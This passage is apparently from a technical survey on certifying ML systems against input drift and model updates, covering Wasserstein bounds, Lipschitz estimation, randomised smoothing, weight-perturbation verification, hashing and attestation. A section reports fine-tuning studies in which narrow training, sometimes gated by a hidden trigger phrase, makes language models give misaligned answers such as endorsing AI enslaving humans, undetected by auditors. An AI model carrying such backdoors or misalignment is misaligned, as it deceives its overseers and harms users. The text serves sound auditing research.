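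Katz and colleagues also formulated a property that would avoid this restriction. It compares two copies of a network and requires that, anywhere in the input domain, their outputs differ by at most a set amount whenever their inputs differ by at most δ. Checking this doubles the number of ReLUs and means searching the whole domain, which is much harder than searching a small region, and in 2017 they could prove the property only for small networks. Even such a proof would cover only situations that the inputs can describe. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network describe one intruder, so no proof about them can show that the network's advice is right for an encounter with two.

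## Bounding the effect of changed inputs

A proof over a region does not cover inputs outside it. An auditor who expects the inputs to change can try to bound the average effect of that change on the system's behaviour. Suppose the model stays frozen, and let v(x) be a *violation score* for the system's behaviour on input x, running from 0 for full compliance to 1 for a clear breach. Let P be the distribution of inputs in the audit and Q the distribution in use. The auditor has measured the average score under P and wants an upper bound on the average under Q.

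### The total variation bound

The difference between the two averages is

E_Q v − E_P v = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) v(x)

Inputs that have become rarer can only lower this sum. Since v never exceeds 1, the sum is at most the total probability gained by the inputs that have become more common, which is the total variation distance. Swapping P and Q limits a fall in the same way, so

|E_Q v − E_P v| ≤ TV(P, Q)

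This bound requires no knowledge of the model, and v may be a yes/no indicator. If 3% of requests are now of a kind the audit never included and the rest are distributed as before, a violation rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 3.1%.

Total variation distance ignores how similar two inputs are. If a sensor that always read 0.500 now always reads 0.501, the two distributions have no value in common, so the distance is 1 and the bound excludes nothing. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, consider such measures unsuitable because new inputs often do not overlap with the old ones.

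### The Wasserstein bound

*Wasserstein distance* takes into account how similar inputs are. We can pair each input from the audit with an input from deployment, so that the pairs together reproduce both distributions, and calculate the average distance within the pairs. The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) is the smallest average any pairing can achieve. It is also called the earth mover's distance, because it equals the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another. For the sensor, it is 0.001.

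If v has Lipschitz constant L, the scores of two paired inputs X and X′ differ by at most L times the distance between them. Averaging over the pairs gives

|E v(X′) − E v(X)| ≤ L × E‖X′ − X‖

This holds for every pairing, including the best one, and therefore

|E_Q v − E_P v| ≤ L × W(P, Q)

A yes/no indicator of whether a system broke a rule has no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose a system breaks a rule whenever its input exceeds 0.5. Between inputs of 0.4999 and 0.5001, the indicator jumps from 0 to 1, so the ratio of the change in output to the change in input is 5,000, and closer pairs of inputs make this ratio arbitrarily large. If every input moves from 0.4999 to 0.5001, the violation rate rises from zero to 100%, while the Wasserstein distance is only 0.0002. Researchers usually derive bounds on the effect of changed inputs from the dual form of the Wasserstein distance, and *Statistical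 Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) treats a Lipschitz loss as essential to that form.

An auditor can avoid this problem by replacing the indicator with a ramp. If the system breaks the rule when a smooth risk score reaches 0.5, v can be 0 up to a score of 0.4, rise linearly to 1 at 0.5, and stay at 1 above that. The ramp is never below the indicator, so an upper bound on its average is also an upper bound on the violation rate. But between 0.4 and 0.5 the ramp changes ten times as fast as the risk score, and cases in that range count as partial violations.

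Now take an audited violation score of 0.1%, a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a measured Wasserstein distance of 0.05. The average score in use is at most

0.001 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.101

or 10.1%. This is true, but it does not help an auditor whose limit is 1%. To prove that limit, the distance would have to be at most (0.01 − 0.001)/2 = 0.0045, less than a tenth of the measured value. Alternatively, the Lipschitz constant would have to fall from 2 to 0.18. The real violation score may not have changed at all. The bound has to allow for the possibility that every input moved in the direction in which the score rises most steeply.

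### How to bound a Lipschitz constant

A constant of 2 would be a good result for a deep network. The simplest method of bounding it uses the fact that a network applies its layers one after another. If one layer can at most triple the distance between two inputs and the next can at most double it, together they can multiply it by at most six. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the general rule for a network whose layers alternate with ReLUs or similar functions:

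L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖

Here ‖Wᵢ‖ is the *spectral norm* of a layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases distances, so its factor is 1. A program can estimate each norm quickly by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix and then its transpose, until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most.

The product is usually far too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the one that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the rule gives 4, but the pair never increases a distance. For ten such pairs, the rule gives about a million, while the true constant is still 1. Luo and colleagues also report an estimate that, if the layers' most-stretched directions are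 random and independent, the product is too large by a factor of about π for each step from one layer to the next. With 20 layers, that would be a factor of nearly three billion. The directions in trained networks are not independent, so the actual excess differs from network to network.

Calculating the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard. Intermediate methods analyse several layers jointly. LipSDP, for example, solves one large optimisation problem over all layers, which gives much tighter bounds but requires a great deal of computation for deep networks. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) split this problem into a sequence of small ones, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of layers. They also restrict the inputs to a region and use that restriction to determine how steep each unit can be there. On very small regions, their bounds come close to the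 network's actual slope at the centre.

Such a *local* constant applies only to pairs of inputs inside the region, but a drift certificate based on the Wasserstein bound needs a constant that holds between every old input and the new input paired with it. Enlarging the region to include them all makes the bound looser again. Other methods sample slopes at many points and extrapolate to estimate the steepest. They are fast, but the true constant may exceed the estimate, so the estimate can't support a proof. The standard form of the attention layers in language models has no finite constant over all inputs.

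### Randomised smoothing

Instead of analysing a steep network, a developer can build a smoother system around it. In *randomised smoothing*, the system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an input can then move before the answer can change. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the network gives the leading answer with probability at least p_A, and every other answer has probability at most p_B, the answer stays the same within the *certified radius*

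R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ = 0.5 and a network gives the leading answer for 99% of noisy copies, its radius is at least 1.16.

The proof considers the worst case, which is the network whose probability of giving the leading answer falls fastest as the input moves. This network divides the input space with a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. After a movement of length d, it gives the leading answer with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). If there are only two possible answers, the leading answer stays the same as long as this probability exceeds one half, which means d < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Because the bound holds in the worst case, it requires no assumptions about the real network, which can be any size.

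The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower confidence limit, accepting a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same answer, this limit stays slightly below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. A million copies would raise that maximum only to about 4.3σ.

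More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results with the best noise level for each radius:

| Certified radius | Correct within the whole radius | Correct on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

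A movement of length 1 can change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each. Certification took 110 seconds per image, and according to *RRISE* (2026), 50,000 images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours.

Later methods have improved on these figures. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary between inputs, provided it is constant within each certified region. As a result, it performs well at both small and large radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius where the best earlier method in its comparison reached 29%. It does this by passing the noise through a local linear approximation of the network, so an auditor would also need a bound on the approximation's error. *RRISE* saves time by training a second network to predict the results of smoothing, then calibrating that network once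 on known cases. Such calibration normally assumes that later inputs resemble the calibration set, which may not hold under drift.

A certified radius concerns one input at a time. Kumar and colleagues extended smoothing to whole distributions, which also solves the problem of the yes/no indicator. Their system adds noise once to each input and answers. The chance of a violation on input x is then an average over a cloud of noisy copies, and it changes gradually as the cloud moves. For two inputs at distance d, the total variation distance between their clouds is erf(d/(2√2σ)), where erf is the standard error function. By the total variation bound, the chances of a violation differ by no more than that. Averaging over the best pairing of old and new inputs gives

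|change in violation rate| ≤ erf(W/(2√2σ))

For small shifts this is about 0.4W/σ, so adding noise in effect gives any network a Lipschitz constant of 0.4/σ. With σ = 0.5, the shift of 0.05 from the earlier example adds at most 4.0 percentage points instead of 10. Meeting the 1% limit would require σ of about 2.2, which would hide the image in pictures whose colour values run from 0 to 1. The audit must also measure the rate for the noisy system, and that rate is unlikely to stay at 0.1%.

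### Jacobian-velocity bounds

A Lipschitz constant allows for the steepest slope in any direction, including directions in which the inputs never move. Landers's bound uses only the slope along the path the inputs actually take. Because that path must be continuous, the bound covers the gradual ageing of a sensor but not its replacement overnight.

The condition that the expected loss changes at most β times as fast as the model's score can fail even if the rule that links inputs to correct answers stays fixed. As an input moves, its expected loss changes at the rate

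(average slope of the loss) × JẊ + Σ_y loss(y) × (rate of change of the probability of y)

The first term is the effect of the model's changing score. The second arises because the inputs move into areas where different answers are correct. A model that ignores its input has J = 0, so the basic bound would allow no fluctuation at all. Yet its loss rises if the inputs drift towards cases in which its constant answer is wrong. Landers adds the size of the second term as a remainder q:

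variance of r ≤ (T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E(β‖JẊ‖ + q)² dt

A simulation shows how much the remainder can matter. Landers trained models to be flat in the direction of drift and varied how strongly the correct answer depended on the input. When the correct answer did not depend on the input, flattening cut the variance of the loss from 0.0092 to 0.00000006. At the strongest dependence, the variance was 0.0055 even though the models were still almost flat. In all 400 runs with some dependence, the variance exceeded the bound without the remainder but stayed within the bound that included it. But the auditor cannot calculate q from the model, because q depends on how the probabilities of the correct answers vary.

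The main field test used the gas-sensor array. Landers trained classifiers for five gases on the first two batches of data, chose the settings on the next three and kept the models frozen for the last five. Landers trained some models with a penalty on steepness along four directions of drift, estimated from the first five batches. Other models had either an equal penalty in all 128 directions or a strong penalty along the drift directions and a weaker one in the rest.

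| Penalty on steepness | Mean loss | Variance of loss between batches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.646 | 58% |
| Only along the drift | 1.24 | 0.340 | 68% |
| Equal in all directions | 1.27 | 0.021 | 50% |
| Mainly along the drift, set for low loss | 0.99 | 0.179 | 66% |
| Mainly along the drift, set for stability | 0.97 | 0.043 | 60% |

The four estimated directions also gave better results than any of ten random sets of four, so the geometry in the theorem is a useful guide to training. The experiment is weaker evidence for certification. The steadiest model identified only half the gases correctly, which shows that a model can fluctuate little and still perform badly. The settings in the last row had reached at least 90% accuracy on the validation batches but averaged 60% in deployment. Landers reports the value of the bound only for simulated data, where it held but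 was looser than the intermediate inequality based on the loss's rate of change.

### When the correct answer changes

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, aim for a certificate in which every term is computable. Let ρ be an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between old and new inputs, L_f the model's Lipschitz constant and L_ℓ that of the loss as a function of the model's output. They state that

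expected loss in use ≤ expected loss in the audit + ρ × L_ℓ × L_f

This bound has practical advantages over Landers's because it limits the level of the loss instead of its fluctuation, and it requires only the size of the shift, not the whole path. Its drawback is that it applies the steepest slope in every direction. Gokavarapu and colleagues propose obtaining L_f from the same methods that verify networks over regions, or using simpler models for which L_f is easy to calculate. For a sum of separate functions of each input, for example, L_f is at most the sum of their individual constants.

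However, the theorem is wrong as stated. It assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs change while the probability that each answer is correct for a given input stays the same. The proof compares the expected loss at two inputs but uses the answer probabilities of only one of them. Suppose the correct answer is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it, and a model always answers 0. In the audit, 99% of inputs are at 0.49 and 1% at 0.51, so the model is wrong 1% of the time. In use, the proportions are reversed, so it is wrong 99% of the time. The inputs have moved by less than 0.02 on average. Because a constant model has L_f = 0, the theorem implies that the error is still at most 1%.

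The inequality omits Landers's remainder, but it still holds if every input keeps its correct answer as it changes, which Kumar and colleagues build into their definition of distance. It also holds if the violation score depends only on the input and the output, provided that the Lipschitz constant covers the whole score and not just the model. A rule such as "never quote a price below cost" can be scored from the input and output alone if the input includes the cost.

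The correct answer to the same input can also change over time. If a tax law changes on 1 January, users may ask an assistant the same questions as before. Both the total variation and the Wasserstein distance are then zero, but answers that were right in December are now wrong. Gokavarapu and colleagues prove that if the correct answers may change, the error rate can go from 0 to 100% under an arbitrarily small shift in inputs. Landers excludes such changes from the theorem, and no measurement of inputs alone can detect them. An auditor needs newly labelled cases, or a specification that somebody updates when the law changes.

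### Can anyone bound the shift in advance?

All these bounds hold only if the shift is at most ρ, and none of them predicts how large the shift will be. Gokavarapu and colleagues let ρ be either a chosen limit or an estimate from data with a stated confidence. The actual shift may exceed a chosen limit, which is a design requirement, and an estimate from deployment data describes a shift that has already happened.

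Physical limits can sometimes guarantee a maximum input shift. If a sensor can only report numbers between 0 and 1, no shift can exceed 1. But with a Lipschitz constant of 2, a maximum shift of 1 doesn't rule out any violation score.

In a closed system, it is possible to derive the shift. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026) concerns a network that simulates an oil reservoir step by step and receives its own output as the next input. If each step adds an error of at most ε and the network has Lipschitz constant L, its inputs after n steps differ from the true states by at most

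ε (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is close to 1, as it is for the reservoir's pressure, the bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. When L = 1.1, it reaches about 1,160ε after 50 steps. The derivation works because only the network's own errors shift its inputs, and it requires a limit on single-step error that holds in every state. In a deployed system, inputs can also shift because customers start asking about something new, and that change does not follow a known equation.

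Past drift gives some indication of the direction of future drift. Landers tested this on air-quality sensors in an Italian city by estimating two main directions of drift before deployment. These directions accounted for 91% of the drift that followed, measured by the squared movement of the average input. But flattening the model along them reduced the variance of the loss in only 4 of 10 runs, compared with 9 of 10 when the directions were estimated from the deployment data. On power consumption in the Moroccan city of Tetouan, flattening the model along directions estimated in advance reduced the variance in 8 of 10 runs, but flattening it along random directions did so in 9 of 10. These tests concern the direction of drift and do not put an upper limit on its size.

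Some systems are unaffected by a particular kind of shift, so an auditor would need to forecast only that the shift will be of that kind, not how large it will be. Kumar and colleagues built an image classifier that uses one randomly chosen colour channel. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.1% however strongly the colours shifted, presumably because the classifier rescales each channel, which cancels the change. Kumar and colleagues leave changes in weather and user preferences to future work.

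Otherwise somebody has to measure the shift during deployment and suspend the approval when it exceeds ρ. In the worked example, the monitor would have to distinguish a distance of 0.0045 from larger ones. This is feasible with a single input, because sorting the old and new values and pairing them in order gives the exact distance between the two samples. With n inputs, the sampling error can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/n) for N samples, according to *Concave Certificates* (2026). At that rate, halving the error for the 128 readings of the gas-sensor array would take 2¹²⁸ times as many samples, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Measurement is far easier if the inputs vary in only a few directions, but then the certificate also depends on the assumption that future drift will stay within those directions.

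## Bounding the effect of changes to the model

The bounds on changed inputs assume that the model's weights stay fixed. But developers *fine-tune* models, training them further on new data, and *quantise* them, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Faults can also alter weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists attacks that flip bits in memory, transient faults in aircraft and space electronics, and analogue chips that store weights imprecisely. In all these cases, an auditor would like to know how much the output can change when the weights change by a given amount.

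### A layer-by-layer bound

Suppose a network has k layers and no biases, the constants that a layer normally adds. Layer i multiplies its input by a matrix Wᵢ, then applies an activation function that, like the ReLU, maps zero to zero and never increases distances. Every Wᵢ has spectral norm at most s, and an update replaces it with Wᵢ′, where ‖Wᵢ′ − Wᵢ‖ ≤ δ.

Let hᵢ and hᵢ′ be the values that the old and new networks compute after layer i for the same input x. Each old layer can lengthen a vector by at most the factor s, so ‖hᵢ‖ ≤ sⁱ‖x‖. Before the activation, the two networks differ at layer i by

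Wᵢ′hᵢ₋₁′ − Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ = Wᵢ′(hᵢ₋₁′ − hᵢ₋₁) + (Wᵢ′ − Wᵢ)hᵢ₋₁

The first term is the difference from earlier layers, which the new layer can stretch by at most s + δ. The second is the new difference that this layer's own update adds, which is at most δsⁱ⁻¹‖x‖. If dᵢ is the length of the difference after layer i, then

dᵢ ≤ (s + δ)dᵢ₋₁ + δsⁱ⁻¹‖x‖

The two networks receive the same input, so d₀ = 0. Working through all k layers gives

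output change ≤ ((s + δ)ᵏ − sᵏ) × ‖x‖

For an input of length 1, with s = 2 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 52 at depth 10 and about 170 million at depth 30. With s = 1 and the same δ, the bound is 0.10 at depth 10 and 0.35 at depth 30.

No tighter bound is possible using only s, δ and k, because some networks reach this one. One example is a network in which every layer doubles a positive input, and the update makes every layer multiply by 2.01 instead. At depth 30, that network's output was already about a billion before the update, so a change of 170 million is 16% of it. An ordinary classifier's scores stay within a few dozen, so a bound of 170 million rules out no realistic change in them.

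Converting a limit on individual weights into a limit on δ can make the result even worse. If each weight in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix may change by 0.00001, δ can reach 0.01 when all the changes have the same sign. With random signs, it would be about 0.0006. An auditor who has the updated weights can calculate the actual δ, but one who certifies updates in advance has to use the larger figure.

### Tracking every permitted weight change

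A tighter method uses the network's actual weights instead of their norms. Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ModelStar*, fix one input and let every weight in a layer vary within a small interval. If each weight can move by at most ε, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ can move by at most

ε(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

Because the input is fixed, the layer's output depends linearly on the weight changes, so ModelStar can describe all possible outputs exactly. It uses a *star set*, which is defined by a centre point, a list of directions each multiplied by an unknown number, and linear limits on those numbers. In a fully connected layer, each weight affects only one unit, so ModelStar needs only one unknown per unit, or 1,024 unknowns for a layer with 802,816 weights.

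ModelStar then passes the set through the remaining layers. If a ReLU could be either active or inactive, ModelStar encloses it in a slightly larger shape, as other bound-propagation methods do. Finally, it solves linear optimisation problems to check whether any wrong class could get the highest score.

The main test network classified handwritten digits and had about 1.6 million weights in six layers. The table also includes VGG19, a large photograph classifier. The table combines results from the paper with those in VeriVITAL's *Weight Perturbation (ModelStar)*, a tutorial for the tool. Zubair and colleagues wrote their own code for the older method, which dates from 2020 and uses linear bounds, because they could not obtain the original code. They measured each weight change as a share of the difference between the layer's smallest and largest weights.

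| Changed layer | Weights in the layer | Largest change | Images proved by ModelStar | By the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first | 802,816 | 0.03% | 189 of 200 | 52 of 200 |
| Digits, fourth | 65,536 | 0.2% | 69 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| Digits, fifth | 65,536 | 0.2% | 92 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Digits, last | 2,560 | 1% | 83 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| VGG19, first fully connected | 102.8 million | 0.01% | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

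These proofs cover changes to a single layer. When weights in two layers may change, the output contains products of unknowns, which a star set cannot represent exactly, so ModelStar encloses them in wider ranges. For some small joint changes to the third and fourth layers, it could verify all 200 digit images, while the older method verified none. Convolutional layers are also difficult because they reuse each weight at many positions in the image. In a digit classifier with five such layers, ModelStar verified all 20 test images for changes of up to 0.5% in the first layer but only about 0.03% in the fifth. On VGG19, checking changes of 1% to the first fully connected layer took two hours per image. Zubair and colleagues did not attempt the convolutional layers.

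Each proof also covers only a single input. For a collision-avoidance network from the ACAS Xu family, Zubair and colleagues tested only the midpoint of each specification's input region. They leave changing inputs and weights together to future work. In *Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks*, Bondalakunta and Prabhakar develop a related kind of set for networks in which every weight and bias is an interval.

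*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* reports that, for ReLU networks, proving safety under every permitted weight change is complete for the class ∀ℝ, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in that class. Problems in ∀ℝ amount to asking whether a polynomial condition holds for all real numbers. The hardest of them are at least as hard as verifying a fixed ReLU network, and most researchers believe they are harder.

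The proved changes are small compared with those quantisation can cause. Rounding a weight to n bits moves it by at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of the layer's range, which is 0.195% for 8 bits. That is more than six times the change in the table's first row, and developers usually quantise many layers at once. But an auditor doesn't need a proof about all possible roundings, because quantisation produces a single network that a verifier can check directly. Proofs over ranges of weights are more useful when nobody can know the change in advance, as with hardware faults.

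### Comparing two networks

Once an update exists, an auditor who has both sets of weights can ask how far the new network departs from the approved one. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, study several versions of this question. The simplest is *ε-equivalence*, which requires of a reference network f₁ and a new network f₂ that

‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in the region X

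If f₁ is the approved behaviour, this bounds the worst-case drift from the update within X. It needs no separate description of good behaviour.

Calculating each network's output range separately and subtracting gives a loose bound on the difference between them. Suppose f₁(x) = 2x and f₂(x) = 2.01x, with x between −1 and 1. The separate ranges are [−2, 2] and [−2.01, 2.01], which would allow a difference of 4.01. *Differential verification* instead follows the difference through both networks layer by layer. In this example, the difference is 0.01x, which never exceeds 0.01 in size. The method can use the same split as the derivation above, but with the actual matrices in place of their norms.

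Teuber and colleagues built a tool for this, VeryDiff, and used it to compare networks before and after *pruning*, in which a developer removes some of the weights and may retrain the rest. On collision-avoidance networks, VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 150 cases. The general verifier α,β-CROWN, which had to treat each pair as one combined network, proved 121 and typically took 15 times as long on cases that both tools solved. On digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved 352 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 175, but α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples, 110 against 62. These results date from 2024, and α,β-CROWN has since improved.

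For classifiers, a small difference in scores does not guarantee the same decision. If two classes are nearly tied, a change of 0.01 can reverse them. Requiring the same decision for every input in a large region usually fails as well, because pruning almost always changes some decisions. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the reference network's confidence is at least δ, a threshold unrelated to the weight change above. With the usual formula for confidence, the leading score then exceeds every other score by at least

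ln(δ/(1 − δ))

At 90% confidence, that lead is about 2.2. If every score changes by less than 1.1, the lead over any other score can shrink by less than 2.2, so the new network must choose the same class.

This condition can hold over much larger regions than a small neighbourhood of one test image. Classifiers for particle collisions at CERN have to respond very quickly, so their designers want small networks. On these classifiers, VeryDiff proved the condition in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN proved it in 18. Some of the guarantees cover very little, because they apply only where the reference network is at least 99.99999% confident. The condition also relies on the reference network's confidence, so two networks can satisfy it while making the same confident mistake.

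Differential verification works best when the networks have the same layers and similar weights. Its advantage shrinks as the weights diverge, and it helps little when a provider replaces a model with one of a different design. Deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as proving an ordinary property of one network.

### Writing the comparison down

Until 2026, VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification problems, could not directly express a comparison of two networks. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output. Researchers therefore had to merge two networks into a single file to compare them. Merging kept verifiers from sharing bounds between copies of the same network, and the merged file they verified was not one that anyone deployed.

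In version 2.0, an auditor can declare the approved network f₁ and the updated network f₂ separately and ask for inputs x and x′ such that

x = x′, x lies in X, and f₁(x) − f₂(x′) ≥ 0.05

If the verifier proves that no such inputs exist, the update does not lower the score by 0.05 or more anywhere in X. A second query covers increases. Users of the language can also declare that two networks are identical or have the same structure, apply one network to two different inputs, refer to values in hidden layers, and specify the number format, such as 32-bit floating point. An auditor could use the language to require, for example, that an updated credit model never lower an applicant's score when income rises and everything else stays the same.

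Verification tools have adopted the format quickly. According to Ladner and colleagues, every group of problems in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in VNN-LIB 2.0. The second track included 50 "isomorphic ACAS Xu" problems that were available only in the new format. Proving a comparison is still as hard as before, although the new format makes it easier to state.

The user links the networks declared in a VNN-LIB query to model files when starting the verifier. The query deliberately does not name those files, so an auditor has to record which ones were used. Roy and colleagues also want users to record the versions of the model format and of VNN-LIB, which people sometimes omit.

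Some updates have no obvious size in either kind of bound. A new system prompt doesn't change the weights, so δ is zero, and an auditor would have to treat the prompt as a changed input. A new filter or tool changes a program, and one altered line of code can reverse a decision. For these updates, an auditor needs a specification of the whole deployed system or has to test the system again.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

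None of the networks in these experiments is a large language model. Fine-tuning studies of language models suggest that even a good measure of weight change may give little information about the behaviour an auditor cares about.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and does not warn the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

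The study included two control groups to find the cause. The effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. All three updates used similar amounts of similar text, so they presumably moved the weights by similar distances, although the study was not designed to measure this. If so, a limit on weight change that permits the harmless updates would also permit the harmful one.

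In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. An auditor who tested the update without knowing the trigger would probably have approved it.

The update can also be simple in structure. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced broad misalignment in a model with 14 billion weights by training a single rank-1 adapter, which changes one weight matrix by the product of one column and one row of numbers. The adapter has few trained values, but the change it makes to the matrix can still be large in norm.

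These findings don't contradict the layer-by-layer theorem, which would hold for any network that met its assumptions. But a bound loose enough to hold for every update of a given size cannot distinguish a harmless update from a harmful one. The models in both studies date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently to the same data. Usama and Qadir's measurements suggest the same problem with ordinary updates, since most of the decisions that changed lay outside the area the developer had declared.

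Deliberate attacks can make even smaller changes. Zubair and colleagues cite work in which flipping selected bits changes a network's answers to chosen inputs while preserving its performance on the rest. Such a change would barely affect the network's average performance on ordinary test cases.

### Proving that nothing changed

An auditor who cannot bound the effect of an update can take the simpler step of showing that the model has not been updated. A *cryptographic hash* turns a file into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. If the auditor records the hash of the approved weights, anyone who holds the deployed file can check that it is the same file. This works for a model of any size and requires no assumptions about how the network behaves.

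The check covers only what goes into the hash. In *Your Model Is a Dependency*, Soto Valero (2026) treats a language model as one of many software components an application depends on, along with the prompt, the output format, the agent's tools and the index from which it retrieves documents. Soto Valero recommends fixing the versions of all of them together. To do this, an organisation first has to know what it runs, but fewer than half of the 26 systemically important banks in a 2026 survey that Soto Valero cites had a central, tool-based inventory of their AI systems.

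Customers who rent a model cannot hash its weights, but they can often *pin* a version by requesting a dated release instead of a general name that the provider may redirect to another model. Pinning relies on the provider's promise to keep serving the same model. It may not prevent what Facchini calls version drift, and it ends when the provider retires the release.

*Attested serving* replaces part of that promise with evidence from hardware. When a server starts, a protected part of the processor hashes the software that the server loads and signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the hashes cover the weights, prompts and filters, a remote customer can check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the approved system. The customer still has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the hardware's protection. The provider also has to offer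 this service and tie each response to the attested machine, because otherwise it could attest one server and answer from another.

Even a perfect match does not guarantee the same output. Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a calculated distribution. With that randomness switched off, rounding differences between machines or batches can still change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. The networks of Szász and colleagues would also pass a hash check, because their weights stay the same while their behaviour changes with the arithmetic used to run them.

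An API user, who sees only the answers a provider's server returns, is in the weakest position. A hash that the provider displays is only a claim unless something ties it to the running system. The user can send the same test prompts every week and compare the distributions of answers. This can reveal a large change, but not whether the weights, the filters or the hardware caused it. It also cannot show that nothing has changed, because an update may affect only prompts that the user never tries.

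Hashes are stricter than stability bounds. Correcting a typo in a prompt changes its hash even if no answer changes, so an approval rule based on hashes must also state which changes require a new audit.

### When the proof concerns a declaration

A developer may refuse to disclose the details an auditor needs. A *zero-knowledge proof* can help, because it convinces a verifier that hidden data satisfy a condition without revealing the data. Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, applies such proofs to a firm running several models that keep adapting and influence one another, for example through shared training data.

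The firm declares a matrix A that states how strongly each model influences each other model, an overall coupling strength γ and a rate α at which each model returns to its starting state. In Nagaraj's idealised equations, the models remain stable together if

αI + γ(A + Aᵀ)/2 is positive definite

where I is the identity matrix. Roughly, the condition requires the pull back to the starting state to outweigh the models' influence on one another in every direction. The firm publishes a hash that commits it to A and γ, then proves in zero knowledge that the committed values meet the condition. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it cannot forge a proof for values that fail.

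Nagaraj first considers a more ambitious scheme, in which the firm would prove a stability inequality for its models' live weights every day. The paper shows that this proof would be vacuous, because once the declared values meet the condition, the inequality holds for all possible weights. The margin also widens as the weights grow, so a system whose weights had grown out of control would pass most easily. Nagaraj therefore has the firm prove the condition on the declared values once for each configuration. The paper's later governance chapter contradicts this result by still describing daily proofs about live weights.

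The revised proof does not show that the declared values describe the real models. Suppose a firm has five models with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, and declares that all five influence one another equally. Nagaraj calculates that this arrangement is stable for any γ below 0.4. In reality, one central model influences the other four, which influence only it, and that arrangement becomes unstable when γ exceeds 0.1. The real system is therefore unstable at γ = 0.2, even though the firm's proof is valid and its hash matches.

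Nagaraj assigns this problem to the people who validate the models. They have to check A by inspecting the shared training data, components and reward signals, and the firm has to estimate the other values from observed changes in its models. These estimates may not fit the theory well, because the theory assumes linear dynamics and the same α for every model, and Nagaraj tested it only on simulations of its own equations.

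For daily monitoring, Nagaraj suggests comparing the summed squared size of the models' states with the level the theory predicts, which can reveal trouble. Someone outside the firm would still have to confirm that the reported sum came from the running models.

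## Bounding drift over time with stability theory

The bounds on changed inputs and changed weights compare a system before and after a single change. A system that runs for months changes in many small steps, and if an auditor adds up a separate bound for each step, the total grows without limit. If something in the system pulls it back towards its target after each departure, the auditor can use stability theory to prove a single bound on the drift that holds for as long as the system runs.

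### Lyapunov's method

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the basic method in 1892. It uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that decreases as the system changes over time. Finding such a function proves that the system stays near a target state.

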